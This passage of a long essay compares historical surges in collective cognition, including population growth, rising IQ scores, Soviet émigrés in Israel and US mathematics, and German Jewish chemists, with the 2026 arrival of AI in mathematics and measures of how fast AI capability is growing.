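where F is the share of production that depends on inputs people cannot multiply by reinvesting output. Roodman recalculated β to suit a model in which research uses up output, and got 4.0. In his illustrative economy, machines and buildings contribute 30 per cent of production, workers and their skills 60 per cent, and natural resources 10 per cent.

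If the number of workers and their skills no longer respond to output, F is 0.7 and β × F is 2.8, so growth does not accelerate. If machines can replace the workers, only natural resources are fixed, so F falls to 0.1 and β × F to 0.4. Growth then accelerates, even though ideas are just as hard to find as before.

With β at 4.0, the loop requires F to be below a quarter. Nobody knows whether F would be that low in an economy with superhuman AI. Laboratory experiments, clinical trials and decisions that the law reserves for people might be hard to scale up. The model also assumes that producers can partly make up for a scarce input by using more of the others. Where they can't, Thorstad's bottlenecks would matter more than their share of production suggests.

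The history of population therefore supports two opposite forecasts. The decades since 1930 suggest that growth would stay about as steady as before even if research effort increased hugely, while the last ten thousand years suggest that growth would accelerate sharply. Both records are accurate, and more data on the past would not settle the matter. The forecasts differ because higher output once led to more thinkers but mostly has not since the demographic transition. If AI restores that link, the longer record is the better guide, although it contains no example of thinkers that people can manufacture.

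### How societies absorbed more people

The gain was slow by the standards that matter for AI. At its average growth rate from the year 1 to 1600, world population would have taken about 950 years to double. Even when population grew fastest, doubling took about 35 years. American research effort doubled roughly every 16 years. As with schooling, societies also had plenty of warning, because a newborn takes about two decades to become a worker.

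Families everywhere shared in the gain from population growth, because the new people were their children, as well as future customers and, in time, voters. Research was concentrated in far fewer places, but its results spread. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere.

Adjustment was slow, and for most of history it brought ordinary people little benefit. Population growth used up the gains from better technology, so a farmer in 1700 could live among far more people than earlier farmers had without being much better off. Incomes rose permanently only when technology began to improve faster than the population grew, and many countries are still adjusting to smaller families.

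Within societies, population growth was gradual enough that it seldom caused sudden disruption. The worst disruption came when separated societies met. Kremer's regional comparison stops in 1500, just after Europeans reached the Americas. Over the next century or so, most of the people there died, largely from diseases Europeans brought but also from war and forced labour. The people of the Americas faced all at once the results of growth in collective cognition that the Old World had absorbed over thousands of years.

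## The rise in IQ scores

Printing, schools and larger populations gave societies more people who could read, calculate or do research. The rise in IQ scores looks like a different kind of gain, because psychologists designed the tests to measure how well a person thinks without help. It is not clear that higher scores mean more powerful minds, but if people's minds did become far more powerful during the twentieth century and societies hardly noticed, that would be reassuring about superhuman AI.

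### How psychologists measure the gain

An IQ score compares a person with other people. The publisher gives a new test to a large, representative sample and converts the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so average scores on the latest version can't show a trend.

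*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack et al., 2026) describes two ways around this. Researchers can give the same people an old and a new version of a test. If the group averages 100 on the new version but 106 on the old one, performance has risen by 6 points since the publisher set the old norms. They can also give one test to successive generations, as some armies do with their conscripts. Both methods can mislead, because a revised test may contain different questions and a later sample may include different kinds of people.

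Giangrande and colleagues used both methods on 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took IQ tests at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about 3 points higher, after allowing for the version of the test. Two revisions of the test together lowered scores by about 11 points.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) provides the broadest estimates. It combines 271 samples, with almost four million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013.

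| Type of ability | Typical task | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Find the next number in a series | 4.1 points |
| Spatial | Recognise a rotated cube | 3.0 points |
| Full-scale (a mix of tasks) | Several of these together | 2.8 points |
| Crystallised (knowledge already learned) | Name a country's capital | 2.1 points |

The full-scale gain is about 30 points, or two standard deviations, but the pace varied. Scores rose by 0.8 points a decade in the early twentieth century, then by 7.2 points a decade from the 1920s to 1935. The rate fell to 2.1 between 1935 and 1947, recovered to 3.0 until 1976, and has been about 2.3 since. Hunger and stress during the Second World War may explain the slowdown, though Pietschnig and Voracek did not test this.

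### The average Briton of 1900

Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* calculates that, if these gains are taken at face value, the average Briton of 1900 would have had an IQ of around 70 by the standards of 1990. About one person in 44 scores below 70 on a current test, and clinicians use a cutoff near 70 when diagnosing intellectual disability. The psychologist David Hambrick points out that a person with that score could not have followed the rules of cricket, which is absurd as a description of the average Briton.

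James Flynn, who documented the rise in the 1980s, argued that people had acquired new habits of thought rather than better brains. One IQ subtest asks children how an apple and an orange are alike. "They're both fruit" earns a higher mark than "they're both edible" because it uses an abstract category, though both answers are true.

Flynn also drew on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Russian peasants in the 1920s. Luria told them that bears are always white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole, then asked what colour the bears there are. The peasants replied that they had only seen brown bears. They could reason well about their own surroundings, but they did not see the point of a hypothetical question. Flynn thought industrial society had made such questions ordinary. More people went to school and took technical or managerial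 jobs, and their work created still more demand for abstract thinking.

This is a good answer to the puzzle, because a person can understand cricket without being used to sorting things into abstract categories. But it fits the Louisville results only partly. Vocabulary showed no significant rise by either method, while the apple-and-orange subtest showed one of the largest effects when publishers revised the test. However, the largest gain between generations, 5.2 points a decade, was in Coding, where children match and copy symbols against the clock, and habits of abstract thought do not obviously make anyone faster at that.

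Several other causes probably contributed. Schooling is one, though scores also rose among children too young for school. Nutrition improved, and children caught fewer infections. Some researchers credit the removal of lead from American petrol and paint with 4 or 5 points since the 1970s. People also became more willing to guess on multiple-choice questions. Television and video games may have helped recently, but they came too late to explain the rapid gains of the 1920s. Scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, although few people there had either.

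If Flynn was right, test takers get their most important help from growing up in a society that constantly practises abstract reasoning, so IQ tests do not exclude outside help, contrary to Hanson's assumption. The rise in scores would then reflect the shared knowledge that Hanson and Grace already emphasise, and would not be separate evidence that individual minds had improved.

### Whether an IQ point kept its meaning

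Comparing generations by their scores works only if the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance: people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to. A simple model of one subtest is

score = a + λ × ability + error

Here λ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and a is the part of the score that does not depend on ability. If a and λ stay the same, the average score can rise only because ability has risen. If ability rises by 5 points, a subtest with a λ of 0.8 should gain 4 points, and one with a λ of 0.4 should gain 2. If the second gains 9 instead, something else has changed, such as how familiar people are with that kind of puzzle.

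In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined whether equally able people from different generations would get the same scores on five intelligence tests, a property called measurement invariance. They used new data on three Dutch tests, including data from 1967 to 1999 on a test for adults, and reanalysed two earlier studies. Measurement invariance failed on some subtests, though not all, so the gains cannot be simply a rise in the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure. Some of the rise may still be real, but we cannot safely read 30 extra points as 30 points' worth of extra intelligence.

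A related dispute concerns general ability, or *g*, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on tests more closely tied to *g*. But they had assumed that knowledge tests were the most closely tied to it and reasoning tests the least, so this finding mostly restates the difference between crystallised and fluid gains.

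Giangrande and colleagues tested this more directly. On eight of eleven subtests, the gains differed from what a rise in *g* alone would produce, and the non-verbal subtests tended to gain more than expected. The differences were small to moderate, and they are uncertain because the model used to estimate them, which has a single general ability, fitted the data poorly.

Some researchers call gains of this kind "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues disagree, because *g* is a statistical summary and not intelligence itself. They note that brain injuries and fetal alcohol syndrome also affect some abilities more than others, and nobody calls the resulting deficits hollow. This is fair, and people who got better at abstract reasoning did gain something. But an uneven improvement on test questions is a poor comparison for superhuman AI, which would have a broad range of abilities.

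### Falling scores

The rise has also slowed, and in some countries reversed. In Pietschnig and Voracek's data, fluid gains halved after 1985, to about 2 points a decade, and crystallised gains almost stopped after 1987. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021), a study of Danish men, cites reviews that found falling scores in seven European countries and in 13 countries worldwide.

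The clearest evidence on the cause comes from Norway, where the army tests young men for national service. Scores rose for decades and then fell among men born after 1975. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) compared brothers born between 1962 and 1991 and found the rise, the turning point and the fall within families. One proposed explanation, that less able parents were having more children, would not by itself produce this trend among brothers, because they have the same parents.

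That rules out a change in who was having children as the main cause. Their summary for general readers, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* (2019), adds that less able men were not having more children. They conclude that the environment drove both trends, but their data do not show what in the environment changed.

More recent work suggests that ability may not have fallen at all. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reviews research on conscripts. In Norway, their arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply in the mid-1990s. One team attributed this to people using digital tools for calculations and to an outdated vocabulary test. Another study suggests that changes in how the tests work and in which abilities people specialise in explain the trends better than a change in intelligence does. The blog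 Conversable Economist (2019) similarly notes that large losses in formal reasoning may come with gains in more concrete reasoning.

Scores may also have stopped rising because the factors that raised them can't raise them much further. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025), a study of Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers, suggests that this is true of nutrition and medical care. But the pattern differs between countries. In German-speaking countries, scores on one reasoning test stalled between 2001 and 2011 and then rose again.

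### Ninety points in three centuries

The slowdown matters for the argument between Hanson and Chalmers. Hanson had suggested that centuries of IQ growth might be enough to produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that 300 years of growth at 3 points a decade would add 90 points. At best, that would produce minds more intelligent than today's people, but the difference would be far smaller than the human-to-mouse gap in his forecast.

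Hanson's answer, which was already in the article Chalmers was replying to, was that growth rates may increase. If IQ gains sped up by a factor of 70 to 100, as growth did between his growth modes, scores would rise by 21 to 30 points a year, and a 90-point gain would take three or four years.

Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up. This is slightly unfair, since the growth modes are an argument of a kind, but they describe population and the economy, and nobody has found a similar pattern in IQ scores. World output grew enormously during the twentieth century, but IQ gains were slowing by the end of it.

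The arithmetic also extends the IQ scale beyond what it can measure. A score of 190 on today's norms is six standard deviations above the average, which roughly one person in a billion would reach. That would be about eight people in the world, too few to calibrate a test. IQ points show how unusual a person is among other people, so they can't measure the distance between a person and a mouse. Chalmers's figure shows that the Flynn effect was slow, but not how capable a society would be after 300 years of it.

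Hanson's case rests more on civilisation's total capacity than on IQ, and Chalmers accepted that economic and cultural development might be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But Chalmers noted that the last gain of the size he had in mind took a hundred thousand years, by Hanson's own account.

### What changed because scores rose

If the whole gain were real, half the population would now reach a level that only about one person in 44 reached in 1909. A change that large should leave clear signs outside the tests. Pietschnig and Voracek mention a few that other researchers have proposed: top chess players have become younger, younger bridge players do better in tournaments, and people publish more scientific articles and file more patents.

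None of this is strong evidence, because young chess players now also have better coaching and computers to practise against, and there are far more scientists. American research productivity fell steeply between the 1930s and the 2000s, even as IQ scores rose by about 20 points. Higher scores may have kept it from falling further, but they clearly did not make ideas easy to find.

Pietschnig and Voracek also found that most kinds of IQ gain were larger where income per person grew faster. Richer countries can afford better schools, so growth may have raised scores rather than the reverse. Gains in fluid ability, which were the largest, had almost no link with economic growth.

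The easiest effect to trace comes from the tests themselves. Some American courts use IQ scores to decide whether a defendant is too intellectually disabled to be executed. If scores rise by 3 points a decade, a test with twenty-year-old norms overstates everyone's IQ by about 6 points. The share of people scoring below 70 then falls from about 23 to 8 in a thousand, and a defendant may lose protection because a psychologist used an old edition. Publishers can fix this by updating the norms.

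Otherwise the rise seems to have disrupted very little, partly because of its speed and spread. Children scored about 10 points higher than their parents had. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen parent would still outscore a randomly chosen member of the next generation about a third of the time. Hanson relies on this rough equality between neighbouring generations.

The gains also reached most of the population. In Denmark, people with lower scores gained the most, but a study of 1.7 million American test results found that the top 5 per cent of pupils improved as fast as everyone else. No class or profession suddenly pulled far ahead of the others.

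There is also no clear period of adjustment to measure. Researchers noticed rising scores by the 1930s and 1940s, but mostly attributed them to sampling errors or statistical quirks. Flynn was the first to describe the pattern systematically, in the 1980s. Societies certainly absorbed the rise smoothly, but they had little to adjust to, since specialists could mistake it for a sampling error for forty years.

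## Sudden arrivals of skilled minds: Soviet émigrés in the 1990s and AI in mathematics in 2026

Soviet immigration to Israel after 1989 was much easier to notice than the rise in IQ scores, which psychologists took decades to detect. The Soviet government lifted its restrictions on emigration as the country became unstable, and immigration then increased Israel's population by 12 per cent between 1990 and 1994 (Friedberg, 2001, *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*). The same proportional increase in the United States would be about 40 million people in four years.

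Many of the newcomers had been engineers, doctors, scientists or teachers, and on average they had more education than the Israelis they joined. Most spoke little Hebrew and had never lived under Israeli institutions. Schools take about forty years to renew a workforce, but these people arrived as trained adults. Their arrival is a much closer precedent for a sudden supply of cognitive labour than the schooling of a generation of children.

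### Wages in Israel

If immigrants lower the pay of people who do similar work, natives' wages should have grown more slowly in the occupations that took in more immigrants. In a simple comparison they did, by a substantial amount, and native employment in those occupations also grew slightly more slowly. The comparison amounts to fitting an equation such as

native wage growth = a + b × immigrant share + u

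Here b is the effect of immigrants on natives' wages, and u is everything else that affects wages in an occupation. The estimate of b is misleading if immigrants tended to enter occupations where wages were growing slowly anyway. That could easily have happened, because an engineer who finds no engineering job takes whatever work is open to newcomers, which may be work that Israelis were already leaving.

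Friedberg therefore used the immigrants' occupations in the Soviet Union as an instrumental variable, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz to study printing. Former engineers were more likely than other immigrants to work as engineers in Israel, so old occupations help predict new ones. But they had not chosen to train as engineers because of how Israeli wages would grow in the 1990s. When Friedberg used only the differences in immigrant share that former occupations predict, the harm to natives disappeared.

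This is reassuring, but the method compares occupations with one another, so it would miss a fall in pay that affected all of them equally. It could also hide a loss if the occupations common among Soviet immigrants were booming in Israel for other reasons.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Mass Migration to Israel and Natives' Employment Transitions*, Goldner and Paserman used labour force surveys from 1989 to 1999 and divided the labour market into small segments by occupation, industry, district, schooling and experience. Natives were generally more likely to lose their jobs in segments with more immigrants, but for men the effect shrank substantially once Goldner and Paserman accounted for which segments immigrants had entered. The pay advantage of skilled workers in Israel also rose in the first half of the 1990s, although a larger supply of skilled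 workers should have reduced it.

Part of the explanation is that the immigrants' skills took time to reach the labour market. Many first took jobs below their training and moved up later. Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, found that immigrants became more productive as they adapted, and that employers gradually paid them more for the skills they had brought. If newcomers add 12 per cent to a workforce but start out half as productive as natives with the same training, the supply of useful labour first rises by 6 per cent. It rises by the full 12 per cent only after they have learned the language and found suitable work.

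Investment in Israel also kept up with the growth in labour, which Duflo thought it had failed to do in Indonesia. Eckstein and Weiss found that capital per unit of labour stayed almost constant when they weighted workers by skill. The immigrants also rented homes and bought food, which gave landlords and shops more customers.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The Soviet collapse also led a much smaller and more specialised group, mathematicians, to emigrate. More than 1,000 left, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to a summary by NBER, an American economics research organisation. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied what happened to American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the émigrés.

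The émigrés numbered only about 300, but they came from one of the world's strongest mathematical communities. Soviet and Western mathematicians had previously rarely met or collaborated, as Harvard's *After the Cold War* explains. American mathematicians therefore encountered both years of unfamiliar work and the people who had produced it at the same time.

Soviet mathematicians had been very active in some fields and much less so in others. This let Borjas and Doran compare Americans whose research overlapped with Soviet work with Americans whose research did not, using records of publications, citations and employers. In its simplest form, the calculation is

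effect = (change in output of exposed Americans) − (change in output of other Americans)

Suppose exposed researchers went from 2.0 papers a year to 1.6, while the others went from 2.0 to 1.9. The estimated effect of exposure would be −0.4 minus −0.1, or −0.3 papers a year. Subtracting the others' change removes the effect of anything that affected all American mathematicians, such as a bad year for university budgets.

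The Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive. They were less likely to write what Borjas and Doran call "home run" papers, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The mathematicians who were in America before the influx produced less as a group. The émigrés' work made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

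The comparison may understate the loss to Americans. Mathematicians who left an exposed field for a less exposed one would have increased competition there, making the two groups look more alike. On the other hand, counts of papers and citations are a poor measure of how useful the work was, so American mathematics could have improved even if its total output did not grow.

### Why fixed posts change the outcome

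Israel's economy could expand to employ more people. A firm could hire an immigrant engineer and sell what the engineer designed without taking a job from someone else. But universities and governments pay for most research in pure mathematics, and they set the number of posts according to student numbers and budgets, which do not rise when good mathematicians become easier to find.

Suppose the number of posts is fixed, and E émigrés take posts that local researchers would otherwise have held. If the local researchers then stop publishing, total output changes by

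ΔQ = E × (q₁ − q₀)

where q₁ is an émigré's yearly output and q₀ is the output of the person who missed out. If 300 émigrés write three papers a year each and the people they displace would have written two, the country gains 300 papers a year. With 300 additional posts it would have gained 900. If the displaced researchers would also have written three, it gains nothing.

The loss falls mainly on people who do not yet have a permanent job, because universities seldom dismiss tenured professors to make room. If a country has 10,000 mathematicians and departments replace 3 per cent of them each year, they hire 300 people a year. Émigrés who took 60 of those posts in one year would make up only 0.6 per cent of the profession but a fifth of that year's hires.

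Competition for posts probably explains only part of the effect. Borjas and Doran found that the effect varied between countries. The number of émigrés who came to a country and its links to the global market for mathematical publications both helped explain the differences. This suggests that mathematicians are also set back when a rival in another country publishes the result they were working towards.

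### German Jewish chemists

An earlier group of refugees brought the United States a clearer gain. In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law removing Jews from the civil service, which included university staff, and in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria. By 1944 about 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had found refuge in the United States, including about 2,400 academics (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, 2014).

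Moser and colleagues focused on chemistry because chemists patent many of their inventions, while much of the émigré physicists' work was secret. The researchers compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Germany had dominated chemistry, so this comparison helps separate the émigrés' influence from a general rise in patenting in subjects where Germans had been strong.

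After the émigrés arrived, patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. But the chemists who reached America might have worked in fields that were about to grow there anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they went to America, because the Nazis had not chosen them for their prospects in American industry. They again found a substantial increase.

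Moser and colleagues found that the gain came from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, and that the inventors already there did not become more productive. If some of the recruits would otherwise have invented things in another field, the 31 per cent figure overstates the gain to the country as a whole.

Neither established chemists nor established mathematicians became more productive when brilliant colleagues arrived. Chemistry grew because the field could take in more people, and companies had a reason to hire chemists if their inventions sold. Mathematics could take in fewer people, and its established researchers became less productive.

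### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians faced another sudden arrival in 2026, this time of AI. In May an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The announcement came on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified the result by the next morning.

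The AI company OpenAI followed in September with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, which found a "singularity", a point where the equations break down. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, that this resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers at once.

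Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that computers have confirmed the logic, but that people do not yet understand the argument. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together in about 2050.

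Ordinary research changed almost as fast. In April, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before a journal accepts them) acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25 per cent, and 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Quanta Magazine put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half by late November. Some of the rise may reflect a greater willingness to admit using AI, but use itself must have grown quickly too.

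### Young mathematicians

Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts) between 17 September and 8 October and published the answers in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). In the survey, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76.3 per cent expected that getting an academic post would be harder.

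The respondents were not a random sample. The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and anxious people had more reason to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. The question also covered only the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying had fallen from 95 to 90 per cent would count the same as one who was already leaving. But almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, so the survey may understate how worried young mathematicians were by the end of the year.

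In written comments about what had changed, several respondents said they feared that someone would use AI to solve a problem in an afternoon after they had spent months on it, and one had already avoided at least two projects for this reason. Another lab had shown work in progress to a visiting student, who later sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of its problems. A few respondents had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work with anyone. One project had stalled for weeks because an important AI-written paper was so unclear that none of its human authors could properly explain it.

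Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least part of the cost themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between buying $2,000 of AI use for a professor and funding a postdoc at $40,000 a year. If funders reason this way, AI could reduce the number of posts even though it does not apply for them.

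Other respondents had benefited from AI, finding errors and earlier results faster or proving in an hour a minor step that would once have taken days. One was getting more done but had become more pessimistic, because AI seemed likely to take over the rest of the job within a year or so. Another thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

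Established mathematicians objected mainly to how the AI companies were choosing and publishing problems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that using such problems to test how capable a model is harms mathematics.

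They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that wants to demonstrate its model has little reason to wait for this. It can announce an answer before anyone has written it up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. Supervisors also give students problems mainly to develop their skills, which an answer from a machine does not do.

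*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within about a week. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would "not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but noted that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb.

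In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argued that many critics were confusing their understandable fear for their jobs with the purpose of mathematics. If that purpose is to enlarge public knowledge, it makes little sense to leave a problem unsolved so that people can keep working on it.

Juhász is right that the interests of mathematicians can differ from those of mathematics. The Soviet émigrés' arrival hurt many American mathematicians without obviously hurting mathematics. But the medallists' worry does not depend on protecting jobs. Somebody has to turn 17 million lines of code into an idea other people can use, and universities have mostly rewarded mathematicians for proving things first. Unless that changes, there may be many new proofs that few people have a reason to explain.

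Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, went further after the October release, saying it had "annihilated" his research field, according to International Business Times UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). He already has a Fields Medal, but a doctoral student in the same field might be looking for another subject.

### Who gets the credit

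Authorship matters to young mathematicians because hiring committees count papers, but the main parties disagree about who should be credited when AI is involved. Quanta Magazine describes the dispute in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

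None of these rules shows a committee how good an applicant is. An applicant's name on a paper could mean two years of work or a well-chosen prompt. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. That would help if authors were honest, but one student in the MIT survey suspected that people were already hiding how much they relied on AI.

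Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that committees judge people more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, and less by papers alone. This seems a sensible way to find out who understands a subject, but it is slower than counting papers and would probably favour applicants whom the committee has already met.

Mathematicians made some adjustments quickly. In August, Caltech students planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would spend 40 hours using AI to work on open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million in computing credits. Thousands of people soon signed a graduate student's letter against the event. Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, both companies withdrew, and by late September the organisers and some of their critics had agreed to look for clearer proofs of old results instead, as Quanta Magazine's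 *Transformation* recounts. Mathematicians can evidently agree on new rules within weeks when they control the event, but they don't control what an AI company publishes.

### Comparing the arrivals

The four questions from the start of the historical comparison give quite different answers here.

| | Immigrants in Israel | Soviet mathematicians in the US | German Jewish chemists in the US | AI in mathematics |
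|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast did the gain come? | 12% more people in four years | About 300 people, mostly in a few years | About a decade | From 4% to about half of new papers in some seven months |
| Who held it? | The immigrants | The émigrés | The émigrés, then the researchers they attracted | AI companies, and to a lesser extent their customers |
| What did it disrupt? | Little that researchers could detect in natives' pay | Careers in the overlapping fields | Little, as far as patents show | Research plans, credit and early careers |
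| How long did adjustment take? | Years, as immigrants moved into suitable jobs | Some Americans never regained their former output | New researchers joined over many years | It has barely begun |

The host societies absorbed all three human groups smoothly. This is evidence that societies can take in a lot of skill quickly, and better evidence than the slow rise in IQ scores. But the largest of the three inflows added 12 per cent to a population. If AI doubled a country's cognitive labour over the same four years, the inflow would be about eight times as large.

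AI in mathematics most resembles the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians. Both brought a great deal of expert work into a field whose funding did not grow to match. In both cases, mathematicians could be beaten to a result by a competitor they had never met, and those without permanent jobs had the most to fear.

The Soviet émigrés were limited in number, and the competition stopped growing once they had found jobs. They also taught courses, supervised students and could explain their own proofs. Americans whose fields were exposed to the competition could switch to others, but AI is spreading through most of mathematics at once, which leaves fewer fields to move to. AI can also produce proofs that nobody understands.

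Established researchers can rent AI for $200 a month and use its abilities in their own work, which American mathematicians could not do with the Soviet émigrés in 1992. AI may therefore raise established researchers' productivity, even though the émigrés did not. How much it helps depends on whether everyone can afford the same models and whether AI companies keep better ones for themselves.

American chemistry gained from the German émigrés because new people entered their fields. If AI instead leads graduate students to leave mathematics, the profession could lose the people who would have built on AI's discoveries. The MIT survey gives reason to worry about this, though it recorded only what students expected to do.

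It is too early to say how the profession will adjust. Nobody yet has figures for a full hiring season since the autumn's results, and Borjas and Doran published their study two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. The effect of AI will also be harder to measure, because Borjas and Doran could compare exposed fields with unexposed ones, whereas few fields of mathematics are likely to remain unexposed to AI for long.

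Mathematics is also an unusual subject because a computer can check a proof, and finding one requires no laboratory, patients or factory. AI could therefore advance there sooner than in medicine or engineering. The profession is small and depends on public money, whereas in an industry that sells to customers, cheaper work might create enough new demand to keep people employed, as happened in Israel. Where AI has to run experiments or needs people's trust, it might also arrive slowly enough for workers to adapt.

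## How much faster AI ability is growing

AI spread through mathematics within months, but mathematics is an unusual field and a poor guide to how fast AI is improving overall. The main broader measures all show AI improving much faster than literacy, schooling or population grew.

### Measures of AI growth

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. AI research effort here means the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much as all the AI systems running at the time.

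AI companies could run 25 times as many equally capable systems each year as the year before, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. The cost estimate is based partly on prices, which fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model by early 2025. Companies also cut prices to win customers, so the true gain in efficiency may be smaller.

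Forethought describes AI labour as growing more than 500 times faster than human labour, based on the ratio of their yearly percentage growth rates. The ratio is smaller if we count doublings. AI labour's 25-fold yearly growth is 4.6 doublings, and human labour's 4 per cent is 0.057 of a doubling, so AI labour doubles about 80 times as often.

AI research effort growing this fast can go unnoticed until shortly before it exceeds human effort. If AI systems did a ten-thousandth as much research as people, total research effort would grow by only about 4.2 per cent over the next year. If they did a hundredth as much, it would grow by 28 per cent, and if they did as much as people, it would grow thirteenfold. Growing 25-fold a year, AI would go from a ten-thousandth of human effort to matching it in less than three years.

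To measure how difficult a task AI can complete, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes.

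In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This was faster than some specialists expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the time horizon would most likely be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

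*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgement by giving models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Every model used the same coding agent, and human experts did the tasks under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

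This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

### Growth rates past and present

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ score | 20th century | 0.3 points | – |
| Literate share of Scottish men | 1600–1800 | 0.8% | 83 years |
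| World population at its fastest | 1960s | 2% | 35 years |
| Average years of schooling worldwide | 1870–2010 | 2% | 34 years |
| Printed books | 1475–1550 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Israel's population, from Soviet immigration alone | 1990–1994 | 2.9% | 24 years |
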